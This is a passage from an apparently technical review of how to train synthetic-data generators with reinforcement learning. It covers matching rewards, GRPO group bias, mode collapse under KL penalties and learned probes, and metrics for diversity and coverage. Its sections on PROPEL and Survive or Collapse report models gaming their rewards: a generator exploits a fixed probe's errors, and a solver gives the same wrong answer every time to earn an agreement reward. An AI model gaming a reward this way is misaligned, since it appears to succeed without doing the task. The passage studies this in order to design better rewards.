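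In the simpler test, forward KL produced more invalid answers than Jensen–Shannon. When the prompt listed the valid answers and the target was uniform, 1.9% of its answers to new questions were invalid, compared with 0.6% for Jensen–Shannon. When the model had to work out the valid answers itself, the rates rose to 18% and 11%. A ticket generator is closer to the second case, because no prompt can list every acceptable ticket.

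A categorical reward also ignores variety within each category. A generator could write the same password complaint 600 times, the same billing question 300 times and the same export request 100 times and still match the target perfectly. An MMD reward based on embeddings can detect this repetition to the extent that the embedding model distinguishes between different wordings.

### Small groups and missing kinds

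An MMD reward requires an estimate of what the generator currently writes, and GRPO usually takes that estimate from one group. *Sample What You Say* shows that subtracting the group's average then introduces a bias, because each output affects the rewards of the others and so affects the average. For a group of size G, the effect is the same as multiplying the weight on closeness by

(G − 1) / (G − 2).

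The paper derives this for exact matches, but the same algebra works for any kernel if the designer leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the earlier weight sweep for the tickets, groups of 64 correspond to a weight of 1.016, and export requests make up 9.6% of the best output. Their share falls to 8.1% in groups of 16 and 5.5% in groups of eight. Groups of four raise the weight to 1.5, which removes export requests altogether. In groups of two, the frequencies cancel and only closeness remains, so the generator collapses onto A.

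A designer can cancel the bias by setting the closeness weight to (G − 2)/(G − 1), where G, the number of outputs per group, must be at least three. Jelassi and colleagues instead subtract a baseline that excludes the output being scored. As the generator's distribution nears the target, the true rewards approach zero, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation mostly amplifies sampling noise.

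No correction can reward a ticket that the generator doesn't write. If export requests have fallen to 1% of the output, 85% of groups of 16 tickets contain none. A group containing only password complaints gives GRPO no signal. In some of Kulkarni and colleagues' runs, a language that the target required fell below 2% of answers, and they say this loss of signal can keep a missing category missing.

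They suggest pooling the counts from several prompts, which would make the frequencies more accurate but not produce the missing kind. Their initial fine-tuning helped by making all five languages available, but it didn't prevent every loss. For the tickets, a designer could also include some prompts that explicitly ask for export requests.

### When the target sample is wrong

A matching reward trains the generator to reproduce the target sample, including its errors. Suppose the company collected its tickets during a login failure, and they contain 80% A, 15% B and 5% C. A generator with an MMD of zero would reproduce these shares, with half as many export requests as usual, and nothing in the MMD would indicate that the sample was skewed. Kulkarni and colleagues and *Sample What You Say* both specify the target shares exactly, so their results don't include this source of error.

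If the designer knows the usual proportions, they can correct this by weighting the target tickets when averaging similarities. Each A would count 0.75 times, and each B and C twice. Without that knowledge, the designer can't tell whether a kind of ticket is rare among customers or only in the sample, so the reward can't correct for the difference.

Chance causes the same problem in small samples. Ten tickets drawn at random have an average MMD² of 0.029 from the true target, nearly as much as a generator that writes 80% A and 20% B. If the sample happened to contain seven A tickets, three B and no C, a generator with the correct proportions would receive a reward of −0.06 for each export request and +0.06 for each password complaint, so training would remove a genuine kind of ticket.

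A generator that copied the target sample word for word would also reach an MMD of zero, so the comparison with held-out examples described earlier is still necessary.

A small amount of irrelevant text is also hard to detect. Replacing 1% of a perfect output with recipes raises MMD² by only 0.00015, far less than the 0.003 that comes from estimating the target with 100 tickets. A closeness gate can exclude the recipes, but text that fails it must receive a negative reward. A reward of zero would equal what every ticket receives at a perfect match and exceed what a ticket of an overproduced kind receives. Kulkarni and colleagues gave a fixed penalty to answers outside their five categories. Such a penalty leaves the best output at the target's proportions, as long as every genuine kind of ticket passes the gate.

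## When trained generators collapse

The formulas in the earlier sections predict that a generator rewarded one example at a time will narrow its output. Experiments mostly confirm this, although the amount of narrowing varies widely, and in two settings the output became less concentrated. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (November 2026) lists the loss of variety in model-written tasks as an open research question.

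Most of the direct evidence of collapse comes from generators that write maths or coding tasks for another model to solve. Their reward usually measures difficulty rather than closeness to target data, and their output becomes less diverse. Diversity also fell under the quality and correctness rewards in the DARLING and MaD-RL experiments. All of these rewards score each example separately, as a closeness reward does, so rewarding closeness should also reduce diversity, although the kind of examples a generator converges on will depend on the reward.

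The experiments differ in how strong the KL penalty is, whether the score stays fixed, how long training runs, whether the generator has any memory of earlier batches, and whether each output starts from a real example. Few vary one condition while holding the others constant.

### PROPEL: rewarding predicted difficulty

To measure a task's difficulty directly, a solver has to attempt it several times, and one attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes. Wolf and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the generator for predicted difficulty. Their method, PROPEL, has four steps:

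1. The untrained generator writes a few thousand tasks, and the solver makes eight attempts at each.
2. A small classifier, called a probe, learns to predict whether the solver will succeed between one and three times. Its input is the internal activations of a frozen copy of the generator as that copy reads the task.
3. GRPO trains the generator. A task that fails basic checks, such as code that doesn't run, gets a reward of −0.2. Any other task gets the probe's score.
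4. The real solver attempts a fresh sample of tasks, so the final results don't depend on the probe.

The probe stays fixed while the generator trains, and it is a weak classifier. Its balanced accuracy was 65% on held-out coding tasks for the smaller solver, compared with 50% for guessing.

Each coding task consists of a Python function, inputs and a hint. The solver receives the hint and five input-output pairs, and must reproduce the function's behaviour on five more inputs. In the table, a task counts as useful if the solver succeeded one to three times. For maths, the table includes only problems to which two reference models gave the same answer. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences the generated texts share, so a lower value means more varied wording.

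| Tasks and solver | Version | Useful tasks | Self-BLEU | Share of commonest topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 3B | Before training | 10.1% | 0.711 | 32% |
| Code, 3B | One probe | 20.0% | 0.809 | 74% |
| Code, 3B | Lower of two probes | 17.3% | 0.714 | 69% |
| Code, 7B | Before training | 5.3% | 0.720 | 29% |
| Code, 7B | One probe | 12.6% | 0.734 | 67% |
| Code, 7B | Lower of two probes | 9.8% | 0.700 | 54% |
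| Maths, 3B | Before training | 24.7% | 0.631 | 61% |
| Maths, 3B | One probe | 41.9% | 0.708 | 75% |
| Maths, 7B | Before training | 16.6% | 0.631 | 61% |
| Maths, 7B | One probe | 27.9% | 0.652 | 52% |

With the 3B solver, training added about 100 useful coding tasks per thousand, but the number of tasks outside the most common topic fell from about 680 to 265. Part of the gain came from the generator writing working code more often. The share of tasks that passed the basic checks rose from 67% to 91%, and the useful share of those tasks rose from 15% to 22%.

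After training, the most common topic was sorting. Both published examples of successful tasks sort a list of numbers and then add up some or all of them. In one, the function computes running totals of the sorted list and returns the last total, which is the sum of the whole list. Sorting makes no difference to that answer, but the solver succeeded in only two of eight attempts, so the task met the difficulty target.

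The maths results are less uniform. Concentration rose for the 3B solver but fell for the 7B solver, by about twice the reported uncertainty. The wording still became slightly more repetitive with the 7B solver. Both cases used the same generator and prompts, so the difference probably comes from what each probe rewarded or from variation between runs.

Each comparison uses the same generator before and after training, so it is good evidence that training caused the narrowing in the coding experiments. It doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

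### The strength of the KL penalty

Wolf and colleagues also varied beta, the weight of the KL penalty, for coding tasks with the 3B solver and maths problems with the 7B solver. Lower values produced more useful tasks but concentrated them on fewer topics, and higher values did the reverse. At a beta of 0.02, the maths run collapsed completely. They therefore used 0.1 for maths and 0.05 for code. Because the sweep changed only the penalty, it isolates a cause of collapse more cleanly than most other evidence.

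However, 0.02 is not a general threshold, because the effect of a given beta depends on the scale of the reward. PROPEL's raw probe score has a different scale from cosine similarity, so a designer who rewards closeness would have to run a new sweep.

A KL penalty that prevents complete collapse can still allow severe narrowing. With beta at 0.05, the coding generator put 74% of its tasks on one topic. Leaving out the penalty doesn't always cause complete collapse, however. Wolf and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, without one to introduce bugs into real software. The share of bugs in the most commonly edited file fell from 74% to 69% on repositories the model had trained on, but rose from 61% to 72% on new ones. The wording became more repetitive on both.

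That result doesn't show that the penalty is unnecessary. It comes from a single run of 30 updates with a much lower learning rate than the maths and coding runs, and each prompt gave the generator a particular repository to work on. Any of these differences could have limited the collapse.

### A fixed learned score

A fixed score gives the generator time to find and exploit the score's mistakes. Wolf and colleagues tried to prevent this by training two probes and rewarding each task with the lower of their scores, so a task had to satisfy both. With the 7B solver, this reduced the share of tasks on the most common topic from 67% to 54%, still far above the 29% before training. With the 3B solver, the wording became almost as varied as it was originally, but 69% of the tasks were still on one topic. The drop from 74% was smaller than the variation between runs.

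These comparisons isolate the effect of the second probe, since the rest of the training stayed the same. The modest improvement fits the theory, because the lower of two fixed scores is still a per-example reward and so doesn't penalize repetition.

In a small follow-up with the 3B solver, the researchers collected tasks that the first probe had wrongly scored as useful. They trained a second probe to recognise such mistakes and again rewarded the lower of the two scores. The best version produced 15.3% useful tasks with only 32% on the most common topic, about the same concentration as before training. They ran each version only once, so the remedy is promising but not yet established.

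The same follow-up shows that a new score can make a generator collapse onto a different topic instead of preventing collapse. When the researchers used the second probe as the only reward, the generator stopped writing the tasks it had previously overused and switched to easy string manipulation, which made up 99.9% of its valid tasks. Just 1.8% of everything it wrote was useful.

Comparing the probe's reward with one from the real solver could show whether the probe's errors caused the narrowing or whether rewarding difficulty was enough to cause it. Wolf and colleagues ran this comparison on coding tasks. The real solver made 53,664 attempts during training, and the share of useful tasks reached 14.0%. PROPEL reached 20.0% with 22,592 attempts, all made before training. But for the solver-based run, they report only usefulness and validity, not the most common topic.

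Other evidence suggests that a changing score is not enough to prevent narrowing. The solver that determines R-Zero's reward improves between iterations, yet in Mishra's Prism experiments, R-Zero's questions still fell into fewer clusters over time.

### Length of training

R-Zero also provides the clearest evidence of when narrowing happens. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) trained it for five iterations with 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3, running each configuration three times. The baseline had a KL penalty with a beta of 0.01 and R-Zero's usual penalty for similar wording within a batch.

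Nearly all the change happened between the first and second iterations. Average agreement among the solver's answers rose from 0.50 to 0.86 in the 4B runs and from 0.71 to 0.92 in the 8B runs, far above the 0.5 that R-Zero rewards most. The questions had become too easy, and by the fifth iteration only 6.4% of the 8B generator's questions were in the range that R-Zero uses to train the solver.

The Vendi score of the questions' embeddings levelled off just as early, as did epiplexity, a measure of how much learnable structure a dataset contains. Two other measures showed no sign of the problem. Self-BLEU stayed flat throughout, and the share of questions whose embeddings were far from those of every question in earlier iterations barely changed.

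Dineen and colleagues' remedy, vocabulary dropout, limits which tokens the generator can use. Before each batch, it sets the probability of a random 15% or 25% of tokens to zero, except those needed for formatting. Because the selection changes with each batch, the generator can't rely on one fixed template. The restriction applies during training and when the generator writes questions for the solver.

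With 25% of tokens blocked, Self-BLEU fell by about half, and the Vendi score was about 15 higher than the baseline's at both model sizes. The 8B generator also placed 17.6% of its questions in the target range. But after five iterations, the generator answered 32% of its own questions correctly, compared with 38% in the baseline. The Vendi score was still higher among correctly answered questions, so wrong answers don't explain all of the added variety.

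The effect on the solver depended on model size. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 39.4% to 43.8% with the 8B models but fell from 38.3% to 36.5% with the 4B models. With 15% of tokens blocked, the 4B solver scored 39.3%, too close to the baseline to show a benefit.

These runs isolate the effect of vocabulary dropout, because the baseline was otherwise the same, but not the cause of the original narrowing. The generator narrowed despite a weak KL penalty and a within-batch wording penalty, and the runs don't show what would have happened without these penalties. Some of the added variety comes from blocking tokens while the generator writes, not from a lasting change in what it has learned. Applying dropout only during writing added more variety than applying it only during training.

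Simply sampling more randomly did not work. At a temperature of 1.5 or above, the generator couldn't fill a batch with valid questions.

It is hard to say how long a generator can safely train. R-Zero makes many updates in each iteration and changes its solver between iterations, so its timing doesn't transfer directly to a generator with a fixed reward. Wolf and colleagues ran PROPEL for 50 updates on maths and code, but they chose settings and checkpoints partly by looking for signs of collapse. Their published topic shares may therefore understate how much the generator would have narrowed by the end of an unmonitored run.

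### A separate collapse in accuracy

Generator-and-solver systems can also fail because the tasks are faulty. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote Python programs and predicted their output. A filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

In one pair of runs, the solver earned more reward when more of its 16 answers to a task agreed, whether or not they were right. Its accuracy on held-out programs rose from about 14% to 67% with the filter, but fell to 0.7% without it. Without the filter, the solver had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the full reward.

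Without the filter, rewarding correct answers didn't help on Python tasks, because the training data filled up with programs that had no single correct output. In a simpler language where every program has one definite output, the solver rewarded for correct answers stayed near its starting accuracy, but the one rewarded for agreement still collapsed.

These experiments isolate the filter's effect on accuracy but don't measure how varied the programs were, so they apply to the support tickets only as evidence about correctness. A filter that removed wrongly labelled tickets would protect the sorting model from bad labels, but it would still let through a thousand correctly labelled password complaints.

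### Memory across batches

Even an untrained generator repeats itself if it has no access to its earlier output. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) sent GPT-5-mini 200 separate requests for five ideas each. In the last 50 batches, 4% of sustainable packaging concepts, 8.4% of creative writing prompts and 34% of exam questions closely matched an idea from the first 50 batches (cosine similarity above 0.85).

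Lingo and Chhajer call this cross-batch mode collapse, but the generator doesn't change between requests, so the last batch comes from the same distribution as the first. Repeats become more common only because there is more earlier material to repeat. The results still show why a trained generator needs to be compared with the same model before reinforcement learning. If 34% of the trained generator's exam questions were repeats, reinforcement learning might not have caused them.

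Their method, Dynamic Context Evolution, adds three components to plain prompting:

- The model estimates how likely another model would be to produce each idea, and the program discards ideas rated at 10% or more.
- A memory stores the embeddings of accepted ideas and rejects any new idea with a similarity above 0.85 to a stored one.
- The prompt changes with each batch. It lists recent ideas and overused areas, points out neglected categories, and rotates through strategies such as reversing a common assumption.

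Every version with the memory at this threshold had a repetition rate of zero, which was guaranteed because the memory rejects exactly the matches that the researchers count as repeats. A check with a second embedding model also found no repeats, but it found a rate of only 0.8% under plain prompting, so the memory had few repeats to prevent.

The changing prompt has better evidence. The researchers compared a fixed prompt with a changing one, using the likelihood filter and the memory in both versions. With the changing prompt, the share of exam questions that the memory rejected fell from 15.5% to 8.1%. For packaging ideas from another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 30.1% to 11.0%. These figures count ideas before the memory removes them, so they show that the prompt changed what the model wrote. The comparisons test the changing prompt as a whole, so they don't show whether the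 list of earlier ideas or the rotating strategies mattered more, and each comes from a single run.

Evidence that memory helps while a generator is training comes from other systems. R-Diverse's solver was less accurate without the memory penalty, but that comparison didn't measure the variety of the questions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) measured variety directly, but in answers to fixed problems. When rewarded only for correctness, Qwen2.5-3B ended up with fewer kinds of solution in 14 of 15 comparisons. On Python problems, the number of held-out prompts it could solve in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22. Replay, which reuses earlier outputs in training, reversed the loss without reducing accuracy, and it still helped when training included a KL penalty. This isolates the benefit of replay for a model that answers problems, but a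 generator of synthetic examples might respond differently because it also has to choose the problem.

### Anchoring in real examples

Another way to keep output varied is to start each synthetic example from a different real one. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) used Gemini Pro 1.5 to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from a toxic web forum, removing offensive content while keeping useful information. For comparison, they prompted the same model to write 100,000 conversations from scratch.

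In samples of 10,000 from each dataset, the average overlap in adjacent word pairs was 0.0037 for the original messages, 0.0038 for the rewritten ones and 0.012 for the conversations written from scratch. The average distance between embeddings was larger for the rewritten messages, at 1.1 compared with 0.99. On a map of the embeddings, the conversations written from scratch formed several dense clusters that did not appear in the other two datasets.

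This association isn't a clean test of anchoring. The rewritten messages came from a forum with its own topics and style, while the other prompt asked for general conversations, so the two datasets would probably have differed in variety even if anchoring had no effect. Neither generator was trained on a reward, so the experiment also doesn't show whether anchoring survives reinforcement learning.

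Anchoring each prompt to a real ticket could protect rare kinds of ticket under GRPO, because GRPO compares only outputs that share a prompt. Suppose a company asks its generator to rewrite one real export request (C) four times and rewards each output for its mean similarity to the target data. If all four outputs are export requests, each scores 0.46 and every advantage is zero. Password complaints (A) score higher, but this has no effect because none are in the group. If one of the four outputs turns into a password complaint, it scores 0.79 and gets an advantage of 1.73, while the three export requests each get −0.58. Anchoring therefore protects rare kinds only as long as the generator keeps to the kind it was given. Rewarding similarity to the source ticket would help it do so, but would also encourage copying.

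Real examples in the prompt are not enough to keep the output varied if the generator doesn't have to follow them. Wolf and colleagues' maths prompt contained two existing problems and asked for a new one from a different area of mathematics each time. Even before training, 61% of the generated problems were on one topic. *Tool-R0* (2026), a system that trains agents to use software tools, gives its generator more specific instructions. A program draws a subject area, a type of conversation, a number of available tools and a number of tool calls, and the prompt requires a task that fits them. The designer can therefore set the proportion of each subject area directly, without real examples.

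Zhang and colleagues combined anchoring with reinforcement learning in their argument-mining generator. It wrote each text from a real one and was trained with a reward from a discriminator and a penalty for similarity to the source text. The published training objective has no KL penalty. Of these trained generators, theirs had the reward most like a closeness score, and they saw no obvious sign of collapse over three rounds.

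Zhang and colleagues' evidence that the generator did not collapse is partly indirect. The entropy of its next-token probabilities fell only slightly, for example from 0.27 to 0.24 on student essays. The discriminator's accuracy also dropped each time the generator changed and recovered after retraining. On medical abstracts, it was 80% at the end of the first round, 63% at the start of the second and 86% at the end of the second. They argue that a collapsed generator's repetitive output would have been easier to recognise.

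A generator that moved from one narrow style to another could produce the same pattern, because a discriminator trained on the old style would do badly until it learned to recognise the new one. A more direct check supports the researchers' conclusion. When they mapped the structures of the arguments, the synthetic texts covered a broader area than the real ones. However, the map only shows how claims and premises connect, not what the texts are about.

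The experiment also can't show what kept the output varied. Removing the similarity penalty lowered the accuracy of models trained on the data, but Zhang and colleagues don't report its effect on variety. The real text in each prompt and the repeated retraining of the discriminator are equally plausible explanations. Separating them would require removing each in turn and measuring the range of topics.

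## Checking the output for collapse and testing the data on a trained model

Training can increase the reward by exploiting errors in how it is measured, so a high final reward is weak evidence that a generator's output is good. An independent check needs real examples, an embedding model and a method of sorting examples, all different from those used to compute the reward. Even these checks only describe the data, so the designer has to train a model on it to find out whether it is useful.

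### A checking procedure

1. Before training the generator, set aside part of the target sample and keep it out of the reward.
2. After training, generate a fresh sample with the trained generator and another of the same size with the reference model, using the same prompts and settings. The reference model's sample shows how much repetition there was before reinforcement learning.
3. Sort both samples and the held-out examples into kinds, with off-target text as a kind of its own, and compare the shares.
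4. Measure precision, recall, density and coverage with an embedding model that the reward didn't use.
5. Read some examples from the largest groups, and run the copying test from the section on closeness.
6. Train a model on each sample and test it on real examples that no earlier step used.

The samples have to be large enough to contain rare kinds of text. A kind that makes up 1% of the output has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 100 texts and a 5% chance of being missing from a sample of 300.

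### Precision and recall by kind

When a designer can sort examples into kinds, precision is the share of generated examples that belong to one of the target's kinds, and recall is the share of the target's kinds that appear in the output. If the target's kinds are password complaints (A), billing questions (B) and export requests (C), a generator that writes a thousand password complaints and nothing else has a precision of 1, because every example belongs to a target kind, and a recall of 1/3, because two of the three kinds are missing.

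| Output | Precision | Recall | Share of largest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target proportions | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Only A | 1 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 60% A, 40% B | 1 | 0.67 | 60% |
| A third each of A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Most diverse mix, including recipes | 0.63 | 1 | 37% |

Precision doesn't detect the collapse onto A, and recall doesn't detect the recipes. Neither detects wrong proportions, since an output split into equal thirds scores perfectly on both. The share of the largest kind, a common measure of collapse, is easy to understand but doesn't reflect anything outside that kind. It is 60% for both the target and a generator that no longer produces export requests. Comparing every kind's share with its share in the held-out data avoids this problem.

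### Precision, recall, density and coverage from nearest neighbours

Many datasets have no obvious categories. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes four measures that evaluate image generators using only embeddings. Each example's neighbourhood is a ball around it that extends to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same dataset.

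- Precision is the share of generated examples that lie in at least one real example's neighbourhood.
- Recall is the share of real examples that lie in at least one generated example's neighbourhood.
- Density is the average number of real neighbourhoods that contain a generated example, divided by k.
- Coverage is the share of real examples whose neighbourhood contains at least one generated example.

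Naeem and colleagues introduced density and coverage because unusual examples distort the older measures, precision and recall. A real example far from all the others has a large neighbourhood, so a generator can get high precision by writing many texts anywhere inside it. In one of Naeem and colleagues' illustrations, precision is 100% but density is only 60%. Recall has a similar fault, because scattered, unrealistic texts have large neighbourhoods that can enclose real examples none of the texts resembles. Recall can therefore be misleadingly high for a generator trained for diversity alone.

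Suppose the held-out data consists of 60 password complaints, 30 billing questions and 10 export requests, k is 5, and every ticket is closer to tickets of its own kind than to any others. A generator that writes only password complaints, as varied as the real ones, has a density of about 1 but a coverage of at most 0.6. If it writes the same complaint a thousand times, that text lies in the neighbourhoods of about five real tickets on average, so coverage falls to about 0.05. Coverage therefore detects lost variety within a kind, unlike the measures by kind.

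When the generated and real data come from the same distribution, the expected density is exactly 1. With N real and M generated examples, the expected coverage is

1 − [(N − 1) … (N − k)] / [(M + N − 1) … (M + N − k)].

For large samples of equal size, this approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.969 when k is 5. Precision and recall have no such formula, and their values for identical distributions vary with the type of data. A designer can estimate a baseline by splitting the real data in half and comparing the halves. A density well above 1 can also be a warning, because it means the output is concentrated where real examples are most crowded.

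Coverage rises with the number of generated examples, which can hide a shortage. If export requests make up 1% of a thousand generated tickets, those ten requests cover about 99% of the ten real ones by the formula. A sample of 100 generated tickets would contain one export request, which would cover about half of the real ones. The generated and real datasets should therefore be the same size.

The value of k also has to be small enough for the rarest kind of ticket. If the held-out data contained only three export requests and k were 5, each request's neighbourhood would extend to tickets of other kinds, so password complaints could appear to cover that request.

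All four measures depend on the embedding model. Naeem and colleagues found that networks pretrained on photographs could behave unexpectedly on handwritten digits and sound spectrograms, where a network with random weights gave more sensible results. A designer can check that a text embedding model separates a few real examples of different kinds before relying on it.

### What word counts miss

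Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a dataset divided by the total number of n-word sequences. The tickets "I cannot log in" and "I cannot log out" contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. "I cannot log in" and "My password stopped working" share no two-word sequences, so they score 1, although both are password complaints. The score also tends to fall as a dataset grows, because common phrases recur, so it should only be used to compare datasets of similar size.

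Self-BLEU measures how closely each text's word sequences match those in the rest of the dataset, averaged over all texts, so like distinct-n it can miss paraphrases. For this reason, Wolf and colleagues' coding generator could return to nearly its original self-BLEU while 69% of its tasks were still on one topic. Both measures are still useful for finding templates and copied phrases.

### Counting diversity among acceptable outputs only

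A diversity measure that ignores quality gives high scores to nonsense. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose measuring effective semantic diversity instead:

effective diversity = number of different meanings among valid outputs / number of outputs.

If ten texts consist of six password complaints, one billing question and three unrelated recipes, the effective diversity is 2/10. Counting the recipes would raise it to 5/10.

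This ratio depends on how many outputs the designer samples, so the researchers also average over pairs. For prose, the distance between two texts is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity).

The most diverse mix of tickets has an average distance of 0.57 by the ordinary measure, almost twice the target's 0.29. If recipes get a quality of 0 and genuine tickets a quality of 1, the mix's score drops to 0.15, while the target's stays at 0.29. The published pairwise formula for programs is less strict because it counts a valid and an invalid program as different, so five copies of one working program and five broken programs would score 0.56.

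To test the idea on code, Shypula and colleagues wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs had the same meaning if all their results matched. They compared base models with versions trained on examples or on human preferences. A base Llama 3.1 model looked the most diverse by embedding distance, but very few of its programs were valid. The valid programs from preference-trained models were less varied, but there were so many more of them that these models had higher effective diversity. They also had higher effective diversity in creative writing, where a language model judged both quality and similarity.

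These findings are consistent with the evidence that rewards narrow a generator's output. A generator can produce more distinct usable examples per thousand but stop producing some kinds of examples found in the target data, so a designer also needs to measure recall or coverage.

### Designing the test on a trained model

A designer can test the data by training the same model separately on equal amounts of data from the trained generator, the reference model and, if possible, real examples. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

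The test should report accuracy for each kind of ticket as well as overall. A sorting model trained only on password complaints would probably label every ticket as a password complaint. It would be right on 60% of real mail but wrong on every billing question and export request.

### Diversity and distance from real data

In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how much diversity helps. They created synthetic datasets at seven levels of diversity for two tasks. For questions about long texts, they lowered diversity by replacing some questions with paraphrases of others. For five-sentence stories, they varied the number of topics. They then fine-tuned models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and measured each model's loss on real test data, which is lower when the model gives the real answers a higher probability.

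In the main experiment, more diverse synthetic data generally gave a lower loss on both tasks, but real data always gave the lowest. Models trained on the most diverse synthetic stories did worse than models trained on real stories, even though the synthetic stories were more varied. The researchers suggest that the synthetic stories were too different from the real ones. They estimated the KL divergence between real and synthetic data at 2.5 to 3.0 for stories and about 0.01 for questions.

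The value of synthetic data also depended on how much real data there was. When Zhu and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed, replacing even 10% of the real examples with synthetic ones raised the loss. When they added synthetic questions to 2,204 real ones, the models improved, though the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again once about 80% of the data was synthetic. Adding synthetic stories to 2,000 real ones made the models steadily worse.

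They conclude that moderately diverse data helps when real examples are scarce and the synthetic data has nearly the same distribution. The evidence that diversity should be moderate is mixed. When they repeated the question experiment with datasets of different sizes, more diversity made the smallest model worse, while the 1-billion-parameter model first improved and then declined. For the stories, diversity and distance from the real data rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The diversity measure, distinct-5, also captures only variety in wording.

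### Diversity in gradients

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, measured diversity by what each example would teach a model. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change the model's weights. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one should also reduce the loss on the other. Their measure, G-Vendi, takes three steps:

1. Compute each example's gradient with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and scale it to length 1.
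2. Compress it to 1,024 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves similarities.
3. Compute the Vendi score of the compressed gradients.

The researchers generated 1.5 million examples for maths and another 1.5 million for natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They drew 300 subsets with different levels of diversity, trained a model on each, and tested it on benchmarks unlike the pool's seed data. They used one generation process for each pool to keep quality similar and compared subsets of equal size.

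The table shows the rank correlation between each diversity measure and the trained models' performance, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly.

| Diversity measure | Maths, unfamiliar tests | NLI, unfamiliar tests | Maths, familiar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word sequences | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
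| Variety of reasoning skills | 0.81 | not measured | 0.70 |
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

A second experiment shows why embeddings did worse. One dataset of maths problems started from 10,000 seed problems and 100 fictional personas, and the other started from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The first had more varied reasoning, and the second had more varied subjects and phrasing. With 10,000 training examples from each, the relative performance score was 54.8 for the first and 38.2 for the second. G-Vendi ranked the two datasets correctly, but the Vendi score of the embeddings ranked them in the wrong order.

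Jung and colleagues then built a dataset with Prismatic Synthesis, a method that clusters existing examples by gradient, generates new ones, and keeps only those that fall into sparsely filled clusters. For maths, they also required at least two of three sampled solutions to agree. Performance levelled off between 50,000 and 100,000 examples with plain prompting or random personas, but kept improving with Prismatic Synthesis.

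A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a million of these problems averaged 75.3% on seven maths benchmarks. Another model, trained on solutions from a much larger model, averaged 72.8%. Their training data differed in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

Prismatic Synthesis selects examples and doesn't train the generator, and its diversity measure doesn't compare those examples with a target distribution. If a ticket generator produced a recipe, the recipe would probably have an unusual gradient and land in a sparse cluster, so the method would tend to keep it. The generator would still need a closeness check. The correlations show that diversity is valuable when quality is roughly constant, but not how much closeness a designer should give up for it.

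### Filling sparse regions

Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, divided a dataset of maths problems into regions, using embeddings from the model they planned to improve. The more training examples a region contained, the more accurate the model tended to be on problems there, with a correlation of 0.81. This doesn't prove that more examples caused the higher accuracy, since common types of problem may also be easier.

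They tested the idea by generating new problems for sparse regions. For each new problem, they chose two existing problems from a sparse region, averaged the two problems' internal representations, turned the average back into rough text, and asked a larger model to write a proper problem from it. For comparison, they also generated problems from randomly chosen examples. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after fine-tuning on 500 or 4,500 new problems.

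| Model | Random, 500 | Sparse regions, 500 | Random, 4,500 | Sparse regions, 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3 8B | 76.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% | 79.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 82.4% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 62.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% |

Sparse regions gave better results than random examples in 17 of 18 comparisons across GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. The exception was Granite 3.1 on MATH with 1,000 examples, which scored 32.1% with sparse regions and 35.7% with random examples. The two methods differed in more than where the examples came from, because the random version used one source problem and no averaged draft. Jayaraman and colleagues tested only maths, and only models whose training data they knew.

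These results suggest that matching the target exactly is not always the best way to train a model. A model that sorts the tickets might benefit from more export requests than the target contains, but if it is trained on too many, it may apply that label too readily to ambiguous tickets.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

Jung and colleagues' results partly support the rule in Havrilla and colleagues' survey that quality mainly helps on familiar data and diversity on unfamiliar data. Diversity predicted performance better on unfamiliar tests, where training on 10,000 diverse examples often gave better results than training on 100,000 less diverse ones. Dataset size mattered more on familiar tests, but diversity still had a correlation of 0.78 with performance on familiar maths tests, and very low diversity clearly hurt performance.

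Zhu and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of data as their real training examples, so by the survey's rule diversity should have mattered little. It helped in their main experiment, but in some others it made no consistent difference or did harm. They also found that larger synthetic datasets could lead to worse models, whereas more data generally helped in Jung and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different tasks, diversity measures and ways of scoring the trained model, so we can't infer one best level of diversity from their results.

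A company would therefore have more reason to favour closeness if its mail rarely changes, and diversity if it expects new products and new complaints. It could check whether the choice had worked by testing the sorting model on both ordinary mail and a separate set of unusual tickets.

### Rewarding an example's effect on training

A designer can also try to reward usefulness directly. *Optimsyn* does this with an influence score, which estimates how much training on a synthetic example would improve a model on a validation set. For a synthetic example z and a validation example v, the score at each stage of training is proportional to

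cos(gradient of the loss on v, weight update from training on z).

The weight update accounts for Adam, the algorithm used to train most language models. A positive score means that training on z should also improve the model on v.

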